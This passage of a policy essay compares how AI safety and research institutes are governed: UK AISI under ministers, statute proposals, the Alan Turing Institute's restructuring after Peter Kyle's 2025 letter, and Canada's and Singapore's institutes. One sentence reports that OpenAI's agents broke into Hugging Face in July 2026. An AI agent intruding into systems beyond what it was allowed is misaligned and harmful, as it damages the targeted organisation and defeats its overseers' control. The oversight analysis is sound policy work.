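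The institute's next step also fitted government policy. It planned to propose voluntary standards for companies on monitoring models, being open about automated research and managing risk. Press accounts of the letter mention no call for a law. The directors may have thought standards would work faster, or they may have hesitated to ask for a bill that ministers had not promised.

The institute's website credits the letter only to de Zoete and Burnikell. Neither led the research, although the director and the chief research officer are supposed to run the institute as equals. The scientists presumably supplied the evidence, but the chief research officer's signature would have shown more clearly that they also agreed with the conclusion.

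The letter's effect on Burnham is hard to separate from that of a cyberattack the week before, which had forced Britain's work and pensions ministry to take services offline. Burnham said that the attackers had used AI tools. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quoted the *Financial Times* as saying that AI had been "largely peripheral" for him in July. It also quoted the journalist Tom Ough, who gave both the attack and the letter as reasons for Burnham's change of mind.

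### Proposals for a statute

A law could make the institute independent of ministers, give it power over developers, or both. If Parliament only let the institute demand any model it wanted, a minister could still suppress the results. Protecting the director from dismissal would not by itself ensure that the institute had models to test.

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. Before the institute was renamed, the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cited media reports that DSIT planned a bill to make the companies' voluntary safety promises binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body. By the summer of 2026, no such law existed.

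The delay is consistent with Britain's usual approach. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes that approach as less cautious than the EU's but more willing to address risks than the American one. A government that hopes to attract AI companies also has a reason to avoid being the first to regulate them.

Pressure for a law has grown. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) called for a ban on developing AI smarter than humans, with the institute as the regulator because it already has the technical expertise. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, a parliamentary committee asked the government, in a letter published by UK Parliament, whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Stuart Harvey, who runs the software company Datactics, told ITPro that Britain should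 consider making transparency a condition of doing business there.

Making the institute a regulator would change its relationship with developers. A company's engineers may show a tester an embarrassing weakness if they expect help fixing it, but they will ask a lawyer first if the tester can fine the company. One solution is to give enforcement to a separate body and have the institute supply the technical evidence, though companies would soon guess that the institute was passing on what it found.

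Supporters of keeping the institute in government give three main reasons. First, it can act quickly. It grew from a taskforce in a few months and later got special permission to hire without open competition. Second, it can combine its tests with secret information from the intelligence agencies. Third, its findings reach people who can act on them. In April 2026 two ministers used the Mythos results in the UK government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders*, which urged companies to take basic precautions and sign up for official warnings.

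The first two reasons don't require ministerial control, because a statutory body can hire quickly if Parliament lets it, and can handle secrets. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, for example, has been a public corporation since 2014, and its inspectors deal with the security of nuclear sites. Influence is the hardest of the three to preserve, because a prime minister pays more attention to an adviser down the corridor than to the head of a distant agency. But Sunak justified the institute by telling The Star that companies shouldn't "mark their own homework", and the same objection applies to a government that approves every report on an industry it is trying to attract.

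A short statute could keep the institute in the Cabinet Office while giving its director a fixed term and allowing dismissal only for misconduct or incapacity. It could also require the director to publish findings by a set date unless an outside reviewer agreed that they were dangerous. Separate legal status alone would achieve less. Ministers pushed the Alan Turing Institute towards defence work in 2025, even though it is a charity outside government.

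Cavanaugh and Camilleri would reduce the dependence on early access in another way, by having the institute do more work that doesn't need a developer's permission, such as setting requirements for private testing firms, improving Inspect and studying how to verify what AI systems have done. British firms that met those requirements could then test AI for power stations and other essential services. The US government would find it harder to sideline the institute. But the institute would know less about the newest models, and that knowledge is a large part of why ministers listen to it.

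Legal power over developers would have limits too. Britain could forbid a company to sell an untested model to British customers, and most companies would probably comply to keep the market. Britain would find it much harder to inspect models that a company runs only inside its own laboratory in California, which worried de Zoete and Burnikell most. A British inspector could examine those models only with the company's consent, an agreement with the US government, or both.

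## AI institutes run by universities and research bodies

Scientists and universities have more control over a few publicly funded AI institutes than over UK AISI or the US centre. The best documented is the Alan Turing Institute in London, a charity that five British universities helped found. In Canada, a research charity runs part of the AI safety institute, and Singapore's institute belongs to a university. All three depend on government money.

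The Alan Turing Institute does general research, applying AI and statistics to subjects such as air traffic control and health. Its history is therefore indirect evidence about AI safety institutes, though the Turing came under the same ministers as UK AISI and hires from the same small group of experts.

### How the Turing governed itself

In 2014 the chancellor, George Osborne, promised £42 million for a national institute of data science. Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, University College London and Warwick set up the Alan Turing Institute in 2015 with the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), now part of UKRI. The institute's board has independent members and one trustee from each founding member, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Jane Hillston appointed to the Turing's Board of Trustees* (2024). Universities thus had a large say in running the institute,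 but its researchers did not choose the board.

In 2023 EPSRC asked a panel of outside experts, chaired by the computer scientist Nick Jennings, to review the institute. In EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024), the panel was favourable about the research but criticised almost everything else. It praised an AI system that had controlled a section of airspace in live trials, work on checking whether AI models are fair, and a group that had answered the government's statistical questions about COVID-19.

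The panel complained mainly about the board. The founding agreement involved trustees in operational decisions and gave each of them a veto. The Charity Commission's *Trustees THE ALAN TURING INSTITUTE* lists nine trustees. If each of nine trustees independently had a 10% chance of objecting to a reform, a majority vote would almost certainly pass it. With vetoes, all nine would have to agree, and the chance of that is 0.9⁹, or about 39%.

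The founding universities had also stopped contributing to the institute's core funding but kept their control. Researchers elsewhere told the panel that the institute competed with them for grants, and that a single university could have done some of its work. Others said the opposite. Some government departments found the institute too slow to be much use when they needed advice.

The panel couldn't work out how the Turing had spent its core grant of £15 million a year, which paid for rent, computers, managers and some research. The institute also hadn't produced a financial plan for the next five years. EPSRC was partly responsible for the lack of a plan, because it had recently renewed the grant one year at a time. Without knowing the next year's budget, the institute couldn't safely start a four-year project.

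The panel recommended further funding on four conditions: a new governance structure, a clearer strategy, a plan for carrying it out, and a five-year financial plan. It did not make funding conditional on particular research topics, and it supported the three aims the Turing had already chosen: defence and national security, the environment, and health. By March 2024 the institute had rewritten its constitution, according to its chief executive, Jean Innes. Its founding universities still nominated trustees, and new trustees from Edinburgh and Oxford joined that November.

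The Conservative government awarded the Alan Turing Institute £100 million over five years in 2024. More than 90 staff complained to the board that same year, according to Charity Times' *Charity Commission considers complaint from Alan Turing Institute whistleblowers*. The institute was therefore in some trouble with its funder, other universities and its own employees before Labour's technology secretary took an interest in it.

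### Peter Kyle's letter

In July 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, wrote to Doug Gurr, chair of the Alan Turing Institute. He acknowledged that the institute was "an independent organisation" but told it to "prioritise defence, national security and sovereign capabilities", meaning technology that Britain controls itself. Villegas (2025) also reported in *Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence* that Kyle wanted a leadership team suited to these priorities.

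The BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence* reported that further government investment in the Alan Turing Institute would depend on it delivering what Kyle had asked for. He also wanted the institute to rely less on government money, which would be difficult. Civil Society's *Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute* reported that most of its income of about £45 million came from government.

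Innes and Gurr published their reply on 15 August, about six weeks later. They agreed to "step up" the institute's defence work and called it "our duty" to help protect the country, according to The Stack's *Turing Institute lines up with UK gov's defence, security and sovereignty*. But Gurr said defence should not be the institute's "sole focus", Technology Magazine's *Alan Turing Institute Faces Backlash Over Defence AI Push* reported.

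Employees claimed that Kyle had threatened to withdraw the institute's funding, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025). Some of them also complained about the institute's governance and internal culture to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. The BBC's *Staff fear UK's Turing AI Institute at risk of collapse* reported that they feared the institute might collapse. About 50 people were then at risk of redundancy.

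UKRI had received an earlier complaint but declined to investigate because the Turing was a separate legal entity, according to Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* (2025). The institute said an independent investigation of that complaint had found no concerns. Legal separation should protect the charity from interference, but it also gave the funder a reason not to look into employees' grievances.

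The Charity Commission opened a compliance case on the Alan Turing Institute to examine whether its trustees had met their legal duties. Such a case is not a finding of wrongdoing. *Alan Turing Institute underperformance review* reports that the Commission closed the case in March 2026 after giving the trustees advice, but the article is from AcademicJobs, a recruitment site, and is a weaker source than the Commission itself.

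The regulator could not have settled the argument over defence research in any case, because its guidance lets a charity accept government money with conditions attached if the trustees decide for themselves that this serves the charity's purposes. Trustees who turn to defence research because the institute might otherwise close can truthfully say they are acting in its interests.

Patrick Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, sat on the panel that chose Innes in 2023 and called her "the outstanding candidate", according to the University of Edinburgh's *The Alan Turing Institute appoints Jean Innes as new CEO* (2023). Innes announced on 4 September 2025 that she would leave. Two weeks later Vallance, by then a minister, told Parliament that the institute needed to go further and committed the government to delivering Kyle's vision, according to Parallel Parliament's *Alan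 Turing Institute* (2025).

Kyle left the technology department in a reshuffle the day after Innes's announcement, but his plan for the institute continued. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* reported that the Turing had removed 78 projects from its portfolio. Gurr resigned in April 2026, and George Williamson became chief executive later that year.

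### What the trustees could protect

The trustees kept all their formal powers, including the power to choose the chief executive. Ministers could not dismiss the chief executive and had no power to sign off the institute's papers. The Turing would score well above UK AISI on a measure of formal independence such as Gilardi's, but it gave in on its research agenda within six weeks.

Kyle could influence the trustees without taking back any of the £100 million, because they had to think about the next grant. The existing grant averaged £20 million a year, a little under half of the institute's income, but it mattered more than that share suggests because core funding pays for the building, the lawyers and the payroll staff. Without it, the Turing would struggle to accept grants from anyone else.

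An endowment would protect the institute better but would be expensive. To earn £15 million a year at a 4% return, the institute would need £375 million, nearly four times its five-year grant. A government willing to pay that much to make the institute independent would probably not have interfered with it anyway.

Companies could provide some of the money instead. The Turing's partners have included the bank HSBC and the drug company Roche. But the 2023 panel wanted a national institute to be "unbeholden to either corporate or other vested interests". This problem would be worse for an AI safety institute, because the companies most willing to pay for it are likely to be the ones whose models it tests.

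Self-governance made the minister's intervention slower and more visible. In February 2025 Kyle had removed the topic of bias from UK AISI's agenda with an announcement. At the Turing, the process involved a letter that soon reached the press, a public reply from the trustees and a new chief executive, and the reorganisation was still going on more than a year later. This gave academics time to object. Rowsell's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* quotes Harin Sellahewa, a professor of computing at the University of Buckingham, who warned that the institute "may no longer be seen as the national institute for AI". The objections don't seem to have changed the government's mind.

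The trustees may also have saved more of the old research than the letter suggested. In an October 2026 interview with *The Guardian*, summarised in UA.News' *ATI head Williamson urges Britain to develop its own AI*, Williamson described climate problems as part of national security. He also planned work on weather forecasting, farming and detecting disinformation. Under such a broad definition, climate scientists could continue much the same research by describing it as security work, though the funder might not accept that for long.

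### Whether the pressure corrected real faults

An opinion piece in UnHerd (2025) argued that the Turing had caused its own crisis. It said that the institute had done little for British AI and had failed to prepare the government for major advances in the technology, and that the complaints came from staff whose projects were being cut. The 2023 panel's findings support part of this argument, particularly on weak management and slow advice, but not the claim that the research was poor.

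EPSRC had a strong case for intervening where the board had failed to fix the problems itself. Trustees have little reason to vote to give up their own veto, and the universities they came from would lose influence if they did. EPSRC could insist on reform because it controlled the grant. It did so without choosing the institute's research subjects, which suggests that a funder can deal with bad management and leave the research agenda alone.

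Kyle's letter combined criticism of the Turing's accounts with a call for more defence research. Fixing the accounts required a better finance department, and moving health researchers to defence would not help. There may have been other good reasons to want more defence research in 2025.

The reforms had not satisfied the funder nine months after the letter. In April 2026 another independent panel found "clear evidence of scientific excellence" but judged the institute's strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory", according to UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*. The panel wanted a single mission centred on national resilience, security and defence. It also recommended "reinstating external scientific advice and scrutiny", which implies that the institute had let this lapse. That is surprising in a body that universities founded, and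 it means the Turing lacked some of the scientific self-governance it was supposed to have.

By November 2026 the Turing was making "positive progress" on value for money, according to the latest review, reported in Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on 'value for money'* (2026). The improvement followed a minister's letter, two sets of demands from the funder, a new chief executive and the closure of many projects, so it is impossible to say how much Kyle contributed. EPSRC's conditions might have produced the same result more slowly.

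Both measures are also limited evidence that the change of direction was right. "Strategic alignment" partly measures whether an institute does what the government wants, so it should rise when the institute complies. Value for money can improve while the institute produces less research. Suppose an institute spends £50 million on 100 useful studies one year and £30 million on 90 the next. The cost per study falls from £500,000 to about £333,000, but the public gets ten fewer studies, and nobody has checked whether those ten were the important ones.

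### Canada's two streams

Canada's AI safety institute has a peer-reviewed part and a government-directed part. The federal government launched it in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. CIFAR, a Toronto research charity that had already run much of Canada's national AI strategy, received C$27 million of this for a research programme. Two academics direct the programme, the law professor Catherine Régis and the computer scientist Nicolas Papernot. Researchers propose its projects and other specialists assess them.

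That leaves up to C$23 million for everything else, including the institute's own office and projects on official priorities such as cybersecurity, which the National Research Council, a government laboratory, carries out. The government chooses those projects. It also decided how to divide the money, and a later minister could move funds between the two parts without overruling any reviewer.

CIFAR's early grants include one on protecting courts from evidence faked with AI, and another on models that treat speakers of some dialects worse than others. The second is a study of bias, the subject that British ministers took away from UK AISI. This is one small example, but it shows how a second route to funding lets researchers propose topics that a minister thinks unimportant or awkward, because the people they apply to don't work for the minister.

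The Canadian arrangement could eventually give the best evidence anywhere on this question, because scientists choose some of the research and officials choose the rest, in the same country over the same years. An evaluator could ask outside experts to rate reports from both parts without knowing which part each came from. It is too soon to do this well because many of the first projects have barely had time to produce papers. Some of the government's security work may never be public. The officials may also have picked harder or more urgent problems, in which case a lower rating wouldn't show that they had chosen badly.

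### Singapore's university host

Singapore's AI safety institute is the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. The government set up the centre in 2022 with S$50 million, through its media and technology regulator and its national research foundation. In 2024 the government also made the centre the country's AI safety institute and decided what that role would involve, though the university employs the researchers.

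Being based at a university therefore doesn't make an institute self-governing. The scientists have considerable freedom to choose their methods, and probably individual studies, but they work within aims that suit the government, which wants Singapore to be a trusted place to develop and use AI. It is unclear what would happen if the scientists and the government disagreed. The university could in principle refuse a task, but it relies on the same research foundation for many other grants.

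The centre's best-known work is a test it led with institutes from several other countries, which measured how well two AI models' safeguards worked in ten languages. The safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker in languages other than English. The topic made sense for a country with four official languages, and an institute in London or Washington might have taken longer to study it. The models were open-weight, so the testers didn't need a developer's permission.

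### Against the government-run units

The table lists these bodies alongside UK AISI. The sums are not directly comparable, because they cover different periods and the Turing has other income.

| Body | Main public money | Who chooses the research | How a government can change the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing Institute | £100 million over five years | Trustees and chief executive | Conditions on the next grant |
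| Canada, CIFAR programme | C$27 million over five years | Researchers, through peer review | Moving money to the other part |
| Canada, government projects | Up to C$23 million over five years | Government | Directly |
| Singapore | S$50 million for the host centre | University researchers, within government aims | Through the agencies that fund it |
| UK AISI | £66 million in 2025/26 | Chief research officer, inside a ministry | Directly |

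**Hiring.** The Turing is a charity exempt from civil service recruitment rules, so in theory it could have hired faster than UK AISI, which had to negotiate special permission. There is little evidence that it did. The Alan Turing Institute's *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*, a job advertisement from October 2026, offered £96,000 to £115,000 for a senior scientist to work on language models that Britain would control. Applications were open for a month, and UK AISI's recruits were used to getting a job in less time than that. However, one advertisement is weak evidence about a whole institute, and a permanent post in fundamental research may justify a longer search than a two-year contract to test models.

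Government-run units have a clear advantage in getting access to unreleased models. Developers give UK AISI and the US centre access to their newest models partly because a government can protect secrets, warn other agencies and, if necessary, pass a law. Companies are free to give universities access too, but they gain less from it. Scientists at the Turing or in Singapore can still study models that anyone may download, but they are likely to learn later about dangers that appear first in the most advanced systems.

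An academic who finds a fault in a model can normally submit a paper to a journal without a minister's approval, whereas the White House reportedly stopped the US centre's assessments with a single instruction. The Turing's staff may lose some of their freedom to publish as they take on more defence work, because a defence ministry usually wants to approve what its contractors publish. A minister with no power over publication can therefore still reduce what scientists publish by changing what they study. The 2023 panel had already noted a possible tension between the Turing's defence partnerships and its work on responsible innovation.

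The Canadian programme has the widest choice of topics in practice. Before 2025 the Turing also had a wide choice, but it spread its work thinly across many topics, which was one of the government's complaints. UK AISI's narrower list has probably helped it build up expertise in a few dangers quickly. Its money also helped. The extra £120 million from the 2026 Budget, described in Professional Security's *Budget comments*, would pay for six years of the Turing's grant.

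The quality of the institutes' work can't be compared directly because their missions are too different. No common measure covers both a system that guides aircraft and a test of whether a chatbot will help with a cyberattack, and citations would favour the Turing because it is older and broader.

Close outside scrutiny may also have hurt the Turing's reputation. Between 2023 and 2026 its funder commissioned audits of its finances and governance, as well as independent reviews of the whole institute, and published the unflattering conclusions. UK AISI may be better managed, but it has not had to show its accounts, its choice of projects and its slowest decisions to a panel of outside scientists.
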